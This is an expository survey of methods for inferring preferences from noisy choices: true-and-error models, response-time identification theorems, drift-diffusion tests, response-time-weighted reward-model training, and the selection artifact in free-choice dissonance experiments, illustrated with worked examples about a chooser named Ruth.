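These results assume that every choice matches the preference Ruth has at that moment. If she presses the wrong key 5% of the time, she will sometimes turn down even a gamble that is almost certain to pay $20, and the analyst will conclude that on those occasions $10 was worth nearly as much to her as $20.

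## What repeated choices reveal about error and changed preference

An analyst who knows only how often Ruth takes the crisps can't tell her slips from her changes of taste. Asking her the same question twice within a few minutes can help. If her tastes last at least that long, her two answers will differ only because of a slip. Answers given further apart can also differ because her tastes have changed.

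The true-and-error model expresses this idea in equations. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, traces it to the calculation that Lichtenstein and Slovic used to check whether error could explain their preference reversals. In each of many sessions, a person chooses between x and y twice, with other questions in between. The person truly prefers x in a share p of the sessions and y in the rest. The true preference stays the same within a session, but each response departs from it with probability e, which is below one half. Errors are independent of each other and of the true preference.

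Someone can answer x twice either by truly preferring x and making no errors or by truly preferring y and making two. The same reasoning gives the probabilities of all four patterns:

P(x, then x) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(x, then y) = p(1 − e)e + (1 − p)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

P(y, then x) = pe(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − e)e = e(1 − e)

P(y, then y) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

A reversal within a session requires exactly one error, whichever option the person prefers, so p drops out of the middle two lines. Adding them gives a reversal rate of 2e(1 − e).

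Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess each choose crisps over chocolate 70% of the time. Ruth always prefers crisps but errs on 30% of trials. Sam prefers crisps in 75% of sessions and errs on 10% of trials. Tess never errs, but she forms a new preference on every trial, with a 70% chance each time that it favours crisps.

| Two answers in one session | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps both times | 49% | 61% | 49% |
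| Crisps, then chocolate | 21% | 9% | 21% |
| Chocolate, then crisps | 21% | 9% | 21% |
| Chocolate both times | 9% | 21% | 9% |
| Total reversals | 42% | 18% | 42% |

The second answer distinguishes Ruth from Sam. Sam's reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Since he takes the crisps 70% of the time, he must prefer them in (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 75% of sessions. The same calculation shows that Ruth has an error rate of 30% and always prefers crisps.

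They give Tess the same result, which is wrong because she never makes an error. Asking twice still doesn't separate response error from sampling that varies from trial to trial, and the model's error rate includes both. Its true preference combines stable utility with anything that lasts through a session, such as a craving or the effect of an earlier choice. The model therefore separates fast variation from slow variation. It can show that Sam's preferences changed between sessions, but not whether his own choices changed them.

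The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose Ruth remembers her first answer in four sessions out of seven and repeats it. Her reversal rate falls from 42% to 18%, and all four of her pattern frequencies become identical to Sam's, although her taste never changes. Experimenters put other questions between the two presentations to make the first answer harder to remember.

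### Thirty sessions of gambles

In his 2021 study of individuals, Birnbaum applied the model to 22 students who chose between gambles online, after excluding two others who answered almost at random. Each gamble's prize depended on whether a marble drawn from an urn was red, white or blue. In one set of three, X paid $15, $15 or $3, Y paid $10 whatever the colour, and Z paid $27, $5 or $5. There were four such sets, and the three pairs in each made 12 questions in all. Each question came up twice in each of 30 sessions, or 60 times in total. The sessions were blocks of 26 trials, and the students finished all 30 within two hours, so any changes of preference happened over minutes rather than days.

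On average, the students gave different answers to the same question 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% of the time between sessions. If the model is right, error alone would produce reversals 13.5% of the time, however much time passed between the two answers. Error would then explain about three-quarters of the reversals between sessions, and changes of preference would explain the rest. Fourteen students showed evidence of changing preferences, and only four gave answers that fit a single set of preferences throughout.

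One student's choices changed especially clearly. For 21 sessions, this student gave matching answers to between 7 and 11 of the 12 questions. In session 22, the student began choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in all four sets, and did so without exception in the last eight sessions. These choices are circular, but they follow a simple rule of picking the gamble that pays more for at least two of the three colours. X beats Y on red and white, Y beats Z on white and blue, and Z beats X on red and blue. The student seems to have adopted a new rule rather than gradually come to like one gamble more.

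Despite this circle, the student's three choice frequencies in the set described above add up to 1.78 over the whole study, which satisfies the triangle inequality. With three questions asked twice, the true-and-error model has 64 possible response patterns to fit and can estimate how often the person's true preferences are circular. Birnbaum found significant evidence of circular preferences in seven of the 22 students. The model did not fit the responses of three students, including the one who switched to the circle.

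A true preference in this sense need not be sensible. Two students gave the same answer to repeated questions 99% of the time, so the model estimates that they made almost no errors. Both always chose the gamble with the narrower range of prizes, even when the other paid at least as much for every colour. For example, they took a sure $8 over a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. Birnbaum suggests that the experiment may have led them to construct a rule of always playing safe, because nearly every question set a safer gamble against a riskier one. Very consistent answers are therefore compatible with the construction account if people construct a rule once and then keep to it.

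### Preferences that drift

For 21 of the 22 students, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew, and the trend was statistically significant for 15 of them. The basic model allows preferences to differ between sessions but has no rule for how they change. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) added such a rule with a Markov true-and-error model, in which the preference in each session depends on the preference in the previous one. Errors affect the responses as in the basic model.

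Birnbaum and Wan give an example with three gambles, which offer a 50% chance of $100, a 58% chance of $92 and a 66% chance of $84. Someone who pays little attention to the chances ranks them in that order. As the chances come to matter more, neighbouring gambles swap places one pair at a time until the order is reversed. A small drift in the weight given to the chances therefore changes one of the three pairwise choices, while a large drift changes all three. If this weight usually moves in small steps, people will give similar answers in sessions that are close together.

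Sam's preferences can drift in the same way. Suppose that if he prefers crisps in one session, there is a 10% chance he will prefer chocolate in the next, and if he prefers chocolate, there is a 30% chance he will switch back. In the long run he prefers crisps in 75% of sessions, as before.

| Gap between Sam's two answers | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| Same session | 18% |
| One session | 28% |
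| Two sessions | 33% |
| Five sessions | 40% |
| Very many sessions | 42% |

For Ruth and Tess, the chance is 42% at every gap. A rising curve is therefore evidence against both a fixed preference with a constant error rate and a preference drawn afresh at every trial.

Other processes can produce a rising curve. If Ruth always prefers crisps but her error rate falls from 30% to 10% as she gets used to the task, two early answers will differ 42% of the time and two late ones 18%, an average of 30%. An early answer and a late one will differ 34% of the time. So practice alone can make reversals somewhat more common at longer gaps. Memory can have the same effect if Ruth repeats her recent answers but has forgotten older ones.

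Neither process can easily explain people who reverse all their answers at once. In earlier experiments with J. P. Bahra, Birnbaum found that 18 of 136 people gave opposite answers to all 20 questions in at least one pair of blocks. If responses were independent, the chance of this for any one pair of blocks would be at most about one in a million, yet these 18 people produced hundreds of such reversals. One person reversed all 60 answers across three sets of questions. Something that affected every answer must have changed. For example, these people may have changed how much they cared about the chances of winning, or they may have misunderstood the task for a whole block. The model would count such a misunderstanding as a change of true preference.

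### The dispute over independent responses

Sam's answers are not iid. If they were, he would take the crisps twice in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of sessions, but he does so in 61%. Researchers have disputed whether real people behave like this in the experiment Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used to test the triangle inequality. Eighteen people chose between gambles from three sets of five, facing each pair 20 times over 800 trials. The statistical test treated the 20 answers to each pair as iid. Birnbaum reanalysed one of the three sets in 2012 and concluded that the answers were not iid.

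In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defended the original analysis. They pointed out that the triangle inequality doesn't require iid responses, even though the statistical test does. If someone drifts from one mixture of transitive orderings to another, the average of the two is still a mixture of transitive orderings, so such drift can't cause a violation. This protects researchers from wrongly rejecting transitive preferences, but it doesn't address Birnbaum's concern that they might wrongly accept them.

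Cha and colleagues also tested for iid responses in a different way, by counting how often a person's answer switches from one presentation of a pair to the next. This test rejected iid responses in only 17 of 540 cases (about 3%), no more than chance would produce. Birnbaum replied that a test of one pair at a time can't detect whether answers to different pairs change together. The test is also weak with only 20 answers. Someone who takes one gamble 70% of the time should switch about eight times if the responses are iid, and the test allows a margin of just over four. If Sam's preferences drifted as in the table above, he would switch about five times on average, so he would usually pass. But if everyone drifted as much as Sam, the test should have rejected iid responses in far more than 3% of cases, so drift within individual pairs was probably weaker than his.

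Birnbaum's own tests check whether reversals grow more common with time and whether reversals on different questions tend to occur together. Cha and colleagues objected that the tests' false alarm rates are unknown. In their simulations of iid data, tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% had actual rates between 4.2% and 6.4%. That discrepancy is too small to matter much here, because Birnbaum's tests rejected iid responses in 29 of 108 cases (27%).

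A more serious objection was that none of the 18 people failed the tests in all three sets of gambles, even though trials from the three sets alternated throughout the experiment. It would be strange for someone's preferences to drift on every fourth trial but not on the trials in between. Birnbaum replied that with so few answers per person, a test will often miss a real effect. He found that reversals grew with the gap in 42 of the 54 combinations of person and set. Because these results come from only 18 people, they are weaker evidence than 54 independent results. But when he combined the three sets, reversals grew with the gap for 17 of the 18 people, which is very unlikely if responses are iid.

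Cha and colleagues claimed that the standard version of the true-and-error model also implies iid responses. Birnbaum answered that this is true only in special cases, such as when a person has one true preference throughout, like Ruth. Sam's responses are not independent, even though his errors are, because both answers in a session depend on the same preference.

Cha and colleagues' criticism of the division into sessions was stronger. The researcher decides when preferences may change, without the participant's knowledge. In the disputed experiment, some pairs had come up twice before others had come up once, so there was no natural place to divide the sessions. But a model that let preferences change at any time could fit any data perfectly by assuming a new preference whenever an answer changed. Birnbaum accepts that assuming a fixed preference within a session is only an approximation.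 He argues that the assumption can be tested if the experimenter asks each question twice in every session, as his 2021 study did but the disputed experiment did not.

### When preferences change within a session

*Supplement to Birnbaum and Quan (2020)* uses simulated choices to examine what happens when that approximation fails. Birnbaum and Quan generated 48 datasets in which an imaginary person answered three questions twice per session. In half of the datasets, the person's preferences could change between the first set of three answers and the second. They then fitted the usual model, which assumes that preferences don't change between the two sets.

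The model's estimates of the error rate were too high because they included changes in preference. When the real error rate was 10%, the estimates ranged from 11% to 19% if preferences changed gradually, and from 26% to 30% if the person drew a new set of preferences for the second three answers. The estimated shares of the different preferences stayed close to the truth under gradual change but not under sudden change. In one case, the model estimated shares of 57%, 23% and 20% for three preference patterns that each held a third of the time. Even so, it never classified a person with only transitive preferences as having circular ones, or the reverse.

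Birnbaum and Quan also simulated people whose error rate depended on what they preferred. For preferences that each held in 25% of sessions, the estimates were 28% to 33% when errors were few and 16% to 21% when errors were many. Someone who makes more mistakes when they want chocolate would therefore seem to want it less often than they do.

Tests of fit detected the changes in all 24 simulated datasets where preferences changed within a session. The measure of misfit should average about 53 when the model is right and exceed 71 only 5% of the time, but in these datasets it ranged from 229 to 9,498. However, Birnbaum and Quan's worked example had 10,000 sessions, while the 2021 study had 120 observations of this kind per student. Misfit beyond the expected 53 grows in proportion to the amount of data, so if all the simulated datasets were as large as the worked example, the mildest violation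 would add only about 2 to the measure for one student, which is far too little to notice. A good fit in the student data is therefore weak evidence that preferences stayed fixed within sessions.

The simulations also leave out someone like Tess, who draws a new preference for every answer. Even in the most extreme case, the simulated person kept the same preferences for three answers in a row. When those preferences changed, several answers tended to change together, which independent errors can't easily produce. Tess's preferences don't persist from one answer to the next, so her answers to different questions are independent. The model fits them perfectly with one fixed set of preferences and a high error rate, and no test of fit will reveal that she never made a mistake.

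## What response times reveal about utility

Ruth always prefers crisps but often slips, while Tess forms a new preference at every trial, and their answers follow the same pattern however often an experimenter asks. Response times provide further evidence. People take longer to choose when two options are close. This happens even when they judge which of two numbers is larger, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1937 study by Dashiell that found the same thing for favourite colours. This is odd to an economist, because people spend the most time on decisions where a mistake matters least. It probably happens because smaller differences in value take longer to detect.

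Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, used response times alone to estimate how people weigh money now against money later. Response times can also help show where an inconsistency comes from. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people who chose a safer bet but put a higher price on a riskier one. If people overprice the riskier bet but choose normally, their prices should contradict their choices mainly when the two bets are close in value, since moderate overpricing can't outweigh a large difference in value. The choices involved in reversals should therefore be slow, and they were.

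### A theorem that needs no assumption about the noise

An analyst can't tell from choice frequencies which of two options has the higher utility without assuming something about the noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times can replace that assumption. In their model, each time Ruth chooses between options x and y, she experiences a momentary utility difference v, which on average equals the true difference. She takes x if v is positive and y if it is negative, and she answers faster the further v is from zero, though the analyst doesn't need to know how much faster.

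Suppose she chooses x with probability p, which is above one half. Let F(x)(t) be the share of her choices of x that take at most t seconds, and F(y)(t) the same for y. The theorem is that if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F(x)(t) at every time t,

then x has at least as high a utility as y, whatever the distribution of the noise. If the inequality is strict at some time, x has a strictly higher utility.

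If we multiply both sides by 1 − p, the left side becomes the share of all trials on which Ruth has chosen y within t seconds, and the right side becomes the same share for x. The condition therefore requires that, for every t, she has chosen x at least as often as y within t seconds. If she chooses crisps 60% of the time, and makes half of her crisps choices and 60% of her chocolate choices within two seconds, then by that time she has chosen crisps on 30% of all trials and chocolate on 24%, so the condition holds at two seconds.

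The proof is short. Faster choices come from larger differences, so the condition means that v is at least as likely to be above +s as below −s, for every size s. The mean of v is

∫₀^∞ [P(v > s) − P(v < −s)] ds,

which therefore can't be negative.

In an earlier example, crisps were worth 1 unit more to Ruth than chocolate on 60% of occasions and 3 units less on the other 40%, so chocolate had the higher mean utility although she usually chose crisps. If she takes 3/|v| seconds to answer, she chooses crisps in three seconds and chocolate in one. Within two seconds she chooses only chocolate, so the condition fails for crisps and the analyst doesn't wrongly conclude that she prefers them. The theorem doesn't establish that she prefers chocolate either, because the condition can never hold for an option she chooses less than half the time. For a single pair, response times can therefore only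 confirm the majority choice or leave her preference undetermined.

Response times can also distinguish two people whose choices look equally circular. Suppose one switches between the three orderings of crisps, chocolate and raisins from the earlier example, always with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. She takes crisps over chocolate two-thirds of the time, by 1 unit, and chocolate over crisps a third of the time, by 2 units. The larger difference makes her chocolate choices faster, so the condition fails. The other person has circular preferences two-thirds of the time and the reverse circle the rest of the time, always by 1 unit. All her choices take equally long, so the condition holds for crisps over chocolate, chocolate over raisins and raisins over crisps. No single set of utilities allows all three. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* applies a method based on response times and choice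 frequencies to two datasets, and attributes a substantial share of the circular choices to genuinely circular preferences.

### Predicting choices Ruth has not made

If the noise is symmetric for each pair, v is above its mean on half of all trials. The time by which Ruth has chosen crisps over cashews on half of all trials therefore corresponds to the true difference in utility between them. A shorter time means a larger difference.

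This helps with a case that choice frequencies left open. Ruth chooses crisps over cashews 80% of the time and chocolate over cashews 70% of the time, but the two pairs may have different amounts of noise. For each pair, the analyst finds the time by which Ruth has chosen the snack over cashews in half of all trials. This is the time within which she makes 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of her crisps choices, or 0.5/0.7 = 71% of her chocolate choices. If these times are 1.6 seconds for crisps and 1.2 seconds for chocolate, chocolate has the higher utility, even though she chose it over cashews less often. Comparing average response times could give the wrong answer, because the right percentile depends on how often she chose each snack.

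If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times predict exact choice frequencies. Suppose Ruth chooses chocolate within 1.5 seconds on half of all trials that pair it with cashews, and crisps within 1.5 seconds on 70% of all trials that pair them with cashews. The analyst can then predict that she will choose crisps over chocolate 70% of the time, without assuming a particular shape for the noise distribution.

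These methods predict fairly well which option people will usually choose, but they predict less well how often people will choose it. According to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, the 2021 version of *Time Will Tell* reported correct predictions for 80.7% of new choices between snacks. The predicted frequencies were off by an average of 23.7 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for a fully specified drift-diffusion model of the same data.

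Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tried the method on lotteries. They ranked the lotteries using only choices that involved one reference lottery, then predicted the other choices. In one dataset, 60 people chose from each of 20 pairs 48 times, and in the other, 30 people chose from each of 10 pairs 20 times.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly, using response times | 76% | 72% |
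| Choices predicted correctly, best of four standard methods | 60% | 59% |
| Average error in predicted frequency, using response times | 21 points | 26 points |
| Average error in predicted frequency, best of four standard methods | 14 points | 19 points |

The first two rows don't isolate the value of response times, because each standard method also assumed a particular formula for utility. Some of the advantage may come from dropping that formula. A better comparison would rank the lotteries by how often people chose them over the reference lottery, ignoring the times.

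### Why the theorem cannot separate noise from construction

The theorem assumes that utilities stay the same and that response times depend on v in the same way throughout. It can give the wrong answer if Ruth's tastes change while she gets faster with practice. Suppose she prefers chocolate by 2 units in the first half of a session and takes three seconds to choose it. In the second half she prefers crisps by 1 unit, and with practice she takes only two seconds. She chooses each snack half the time but chooses crisps faster, so by the condition she prefers crisps, although chocolate was better by 0.5 units on average.

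The second assumption also makes it possible to compare utility between moods, which choices alone don't allow. If Ruth takes one second to choose in a salty mood and one second in a sweet mood, the model treats the two preferences as equally strong. But if hunger makes her hasty, she will seem to care more about snacks when she is hungry.

Even when both assumptions hold, v could come from Ruth misreading a stable value or from her working out a new one each time. If v has the same distribution in both cases, so do her choices and response times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept both interpretations. They also prove that any pattern of choices and response times for a single pair fits some model of their kind, so a good fit is no evidence for the noise account. Accidental key presses are also a problem, because if Ruth quickly presses the wrong key, the model records a strong momentary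 preference for chocolate.

### Testing the drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is more specific about where response times come from, so it is easier to refute. With fixed bounds, it predicts that Ruth's quick choices favour crisps exactly as often as her slow ones. But in tasks with a right answer, people's errors are often slower than their correct responses. Researchers therefore often let the bounds move closer together during a decision. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki showed in 2018 that narrowing the bounds this way can be the best policy when thinking takes effort. Someone still undecided after a long time has probably learned that the options are about equally good, so thinking longer would help little.

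Moving bounds make the model more flexible, which raises the worry that it could fit anything. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, show that it can't. If the bound at time t is b(t) and the drift is v, the log-odds that a choice made at time t is for crisps are

L(t) = 2v × b(t).

With a drift of 0.5, a bound that falls from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of crisps from 73% to 62%. Choices at each moment therefore reveal the product of drift and bound. To separate the two, recall that the average evidence at the moment of choice equals the drift times the mean decision time. If P(t) is the probability that a choice made at time t is for crisps, this gives

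v² = mean of [L(t) × (2P(t) − 1)] / (2 × mean decision time),

where the first mean is over all of Ruth's choices. With a fixed bound of 1, log-odds of 1 and a mean time of 0.92 seconds, v² is 0.46/1.85 = 0.25, so the drift is 0.5.

The drift and the bound together imply a complete distribution of decision times. If the observed times don't match it, no version of the model with a constant drift and symmetric bounds is right, however the bounds change over time. A mismatch would count against the model on both the noise account and the construction account.

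### Learning rewards from choices and times

Researchers usually train reward models on which of two AI outputs an annotator chose and leave out how long the choice took. Sawarni and colleagues use both, assuming a drift-diffusion model with fixed bounds. If each choice of crisps scores +1 and each choice of chocolate scores −1, then with drift v and bound a, the mean score is tanh(av) and the mean decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av). Dividing the mean score by the mean decision time gives v/a.

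| Drift v | Bound a | Mean choice | Mean time (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 3.05 | 0.25 |

The last two rows have the same choice frequencies but very different ratios. The ratio still depends on how cautious a person is, since doubling the bound halves the ratio. If everyone has the same bound, as Sawarni and colleagues assume, the ratio gives utility differences on a common scale.

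Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a bound of 1, raising the drift from 3 to 4 changes the choice probability only from 99.8% to just under 100%, but it cuts the mean decision time by a quarter. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in an output's features, the error in estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially with response times added. For a single pair with a drift of 3, their formulas imply that an analyst without response times needs about 34 times as many observations to reach the same precision. With a drift of 0.5, the analyst needs only about 18% more, so response times help least with close pairs, where people reverse their choices most often.

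In practice, annotators may see each pair only once, so the analyst has to predict its mean decision time from other pairs. An error in that prediction feeds straight into the reward. If the true ratio is 0.50 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimate falls to 0.45. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to prevent this. It is the average of

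[Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t]²,

where Y is the choice, T the observed time, t the predicted mean time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the reward difference and r the estimate that training adjusts. The remaining error depends on the product of the error in t and the error in r₀. If both are 10% too high, the estimate is about 0.505. They prove that with this loss, a reward model learns essentially as fast as if it had the true mean times. It also did better than a loss based on choices alone in their experiments, which used synthetic and partly synthetic data and included a task with images.

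Recorded times also include the time spent taking in the options, which *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* calls non-decision time. If the analyst in the first row of the table fails to subtract two seconds of reading, the ratio drops from 0.50 to 0.16. The loss is robust to small errors in the assumed reading time. But an annotator may need a minute to read two long answers and only a few seconds to decide between them. Because reading time varies with the text, longer answers could look closer in quality than they are.

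### Ranking times instead of measuring them

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks each group from the fastest choice to the slowest instead of relying on exact decision times. The reward model then learns to give faster choices larger differences in reward. If an annotator takes twice as long over every choice, the ranking stays the same.

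Training uses Luce's rule repeatedly. Suppose the model gives one comparison a reward difference of 2 and another a difference of 1, each in favour of the option the annotator chose. A dummy item with a value of 0 always goes last. The probability of the observed ranking is

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49,

and training adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings more probable. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so an analyst can mix timed and untimed data.

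Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on artificial choices with simulated response times, including cases where groups responded at different speeds. Their method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% as much data. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in those times. But they didn't use recorded human response times. They took the signal of preference strength from annotator agreement in their language-model test and from simulated scores in their control tasks.

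Ranking limits the damage from distraction. If an annotator answers the phone and takes five minutes over one comparison, that comparison simply goes last in its group, but the model still wrongly learns that the preference was weak. Grouping by annotator doesn't correct for reading time, so the analyst would also need to group comparisons by length, which leaves fewer in each group to rank.

### Averaging over people who disagree

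Annotators also have different preferences. Suppose 60% of them favour crisps with a drift of 1, 40% favour chocolate with a drift of 3, and all have a bound of 1. If drift towards crisps counts as positive, the average drift is −0.6, so chocolate has the higher average utility. But crisps get about 53% of the choices, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data ranks crisps first. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't help, since the ratio is about +0.10, which also favours crisps.

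In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) recover the average drift by weighting each choice according to its response time. With a bound of 1, the weight is about 3 for a choice made in a quarter of a second, 1 at half a second and 0.16 at one second. They prove that the weighted average of the choices, scored +1 and −1, equals the average drift in expectation, whatever the mix of preferences. The analyst doesn't need to know who made which choice, and each person can answer just once.

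The weights depend on the bound, which the analyst has to estimate. A very quick decision happens when noise carries the evidence to the bound almost at once, so the number of such decisions depends mainly on how far away the bound is. For a large number λ,

b ≈ −ln(mean of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ).

This mean depends mostly on the quickest choices. Echenique and colleagues combine estimates at two values of λ to reduce the bias, and prove that the resulting estimate of average utility approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

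The method relies on quick choices, so it is sensitive to small timing errors. If the analyst fails to subtract a tenth of a second of reading time, the weight of a quarter-second choice falls from 3 to about 1.9. An annotator who clicks the left-hand answer without reading will also have a large influence. Differences in caution cause a similar problem, because the main results assume that everyone has the same bound. If people who like chocolate are simply hastier, the analyst will mistake their haste for strong feeling. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal bounds and reading time.

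They tested the method on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between money sooner and money later. The method did about as well as a version that already had the right bound, while the estimate from choices alone stayed biased however much data they added. They couldn't test it on the standard comparison datasets used to train language models, because those don't record response times.

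## Whether preferences shift after a choice once selection is accounted for

Utility is harder to infer from someone's choices if each choice changes it. Most of the evidence that this happens comes from free-choice experiments like Jack Brehm's from 1956, in which people rate several items, choose between two of them and then rate them all again.

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm asked 225 female students to rate eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He told most of them that they could choose one of two products to keep as payment, though this was a cover story. He boxed the chosen product and put it with the student's belongings, and the students then rated everything again. When the two products had started no more than a point and a half apart, the chosen one rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one fell by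 0.66, so the gap grew by 0.92. When they had started two or three points apart, the gap grew by 0.62. Among students who read reports on both products before the second rating, the gap grew by 0.79 for the closer pairs and 0.11 for the others. Brehm gave another 30 students a product as a supposed gift. They rated it no higher afterwards, so believing that they owned something didn't by itself explain the results.

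### Spreading when nothing has changed

In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this design can produce spreading even if choices have no effect on preferences. Suppose Ruth values chocolate at 6.5 on a ten-point scale and crisps at 7.5, but her ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 7. She then chooses between them and takes the crisps, which she really does like more, 80% of the time. Her second ratings average 6.5 and 7.5, whatever she chose. If she took the crisps, the chosen snack has gone up by half a point on average and the rejected one has gone down by half a point, which is a spread of 1. If she took the chocolate, the spread is −1. The expected spread is therefore

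0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6,

although her liking for both snacks stayed the same. The choice didn't move her ratings. It only told the experimenter which way they were likely to move.

For the argument to hold, ratings must be right on average, they must contain some error, and choices must depend at least partly on preferences. All three conditions are very plausible.

Brehm's gift group doesn't solve the problem, because he excluded 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. That left mostly students whose choice confirmed their first ratings, while the gift group included everyone. Brehm checked the excluded students and found that their ratings had, if anything, also moved towards their choices. But the artifact would also produce this shift, because a student who rates the lamp above the toaster and then takes the toaster has probably misjudged at least one of them in the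 first rating.

The same reasoning applies to experiments with a second choice. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom had four-year-olds choose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third one. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had made the first choice. However, if A is the sticker a child chose, B the one they rejected and C the third, the child probably has one of the three rankings that put A above B. In two of those three, C is also above B. So even if choosing has no effect, the child should take B only about a third of the time.

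In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose preferences never changed. They ran 10,000 simulated experiments, each with ten people and 80 items. On average, ratings of chosen items rose relative to ratings of rejected ones after difficult choices, but barely did after easy ones. When two ratings are far apart, the choice adds little information about which item the person prefers. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so finding it in an ordinary free-choice experiment is no evidence for the theory.

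Noise in choices makes the artifact smaller. If Ruth took the crisps only 60% of the time, the expected spread would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and if she chose at random it would be zero. *When Flexibility Is Stable* credits Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski with a formal version of this point, made in reply to Chen and Risen.

If Ruth's ratings had no noise, two snacks with the same rating would have the same value, and there would be no artifact. As her first ratings get noisier, snacks with equal ratings can differ more in value, so the artifact grows. In the simulations it shrank again when the noise was very large. Izuma and Murayama explain that noise in the second rating then masks the difference between the items. Noise that averages to zero wouldn't do this on its own, so the reason is probably that very noisy ratings pile up at both ends of the scale, which brings the averages closer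 together. Whatever the reason, anything that affects noise can affect spreading, so if people in one condition are more distracted than people in another, an experimenter could mistake the resulting difference in spreading for a difference in dissonance.

### A mistake in the proof

Chen and Risen also claimed to prove that their conditions always lead to positive spreading on average. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) that this is false. The proof assumes that if Ruth first rates crisps two points above chocolate, her second ratings will also be two points apart on average. But a two-point gap is usually partly due to chance, and that part won't recur in her second ratings.

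In their counterexample, the true value of chocolate is 1, 2 or 3 and that of crisps is 2, 3 or 4, with all combinations equally likely. Suppose each rating is a point too high 20% of the time and a point too low another 20%, and Ruth picks the snack she likes less 10% of the time. When crisps are two points ahead in her first ratings, the paper's formulas imply that they will be only 1.67 points ahead on average in her second. The expected spread is −0.2, so the ratings move slightly against her choices.

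This doesn't make the free-choice experiment valid. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that when two items start with equal ratings, as in the example with 6.5 and 7.5, the artifact is always positive under very weak assumptions. They agree that the design is flawed, since a sound experiment should show no change in people whose preferences don't change. But they think the older literature is still informative, because if spreading were only an artifact, researchers should often have found negative spreading. This argument is fairly weak, because researchers interested in dissonance mostly used items with similar ratings, for which the artifact tends to be positive, and journals may not have published the negative results.

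### Putting the choice last

An experimenter can measure the selection artifact by having some people rate the items twice before they choose. Their choice is as informative about their preferences as anyone else's, but it can't have affected ratings they have already given. If ratings spread further apart in a second group, who choose after the first rating and before the second, the extra spread should be an effect of choosing.

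Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. Both groups showed clear spreading, and the difference between them was small. The students who chose last didn't know the choice was coming, so they couldn't have been preparing for it. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, leaving out students who chose before the second ranking and picked the lower-ranked print, they got a statistically significant effect of choosing.

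However, the experiment was too small to show that choosing has no effect. The difference between the groups was 0.45 ranks, with a margin of error of about 1.3 ranks. In a second experiment with 100 students, each person made one relevant choice and expected to receive the print they picked. This time the difference was one rank, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, thought that earlier experiments might have missed an effect because ratings of liking have no consequences. They asked hungry people in Melbourne to bid up to 4 Australian dollars for snacks. At the end, a computer drew a random price for one of the snacks a person had chosen. If the person's bid was at least that high, they bought the snack at that price. The best strategy is to bid what the snack is worth to you, because your bid determines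 whether you buy it but not how much you pay. Raising a bid just to seem consistent could therefore cost money.

| Experiment | Spread when people chose between the two valuations | Spread when people chose after both |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Risen, first experiment | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks |
| Chen and Risen, second experiment | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks |
| Voigt and colleagues, liking on an eight-point scale | 0.30 points | 0.40 points |
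| Voigt and colleagues, bids for snacks on sale | 40 cents | 1 cent |
| Voigt and colleagues, hypothetical bids for snacks not on sale | 39 cents | 1 cent |

Choosing seems to have had a substantial effect on bids but none on ratings of liking. The result for liking is weak evidence, though, because people's first and second ratings had a correlation of only 0.13, compared with 0.80 and 0.87 for bids. A real effect would be hard to detect in ratings that noisy.

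The figure of 1 cent is surprisingly small. Even fairly reliable bids contain some error, so later choices should predict some of the change in bids, as they predicted changes in rank for Chen and Risen. People may have chosen more carelessly at the end of the session. That would shrink the artifact in the control condition, so subtracting it would remove too little. Chen and Risen checked for this kind of problem in their first experiment and found that people chose the lower-ranked print about equally often in both groups (30% and 28%).

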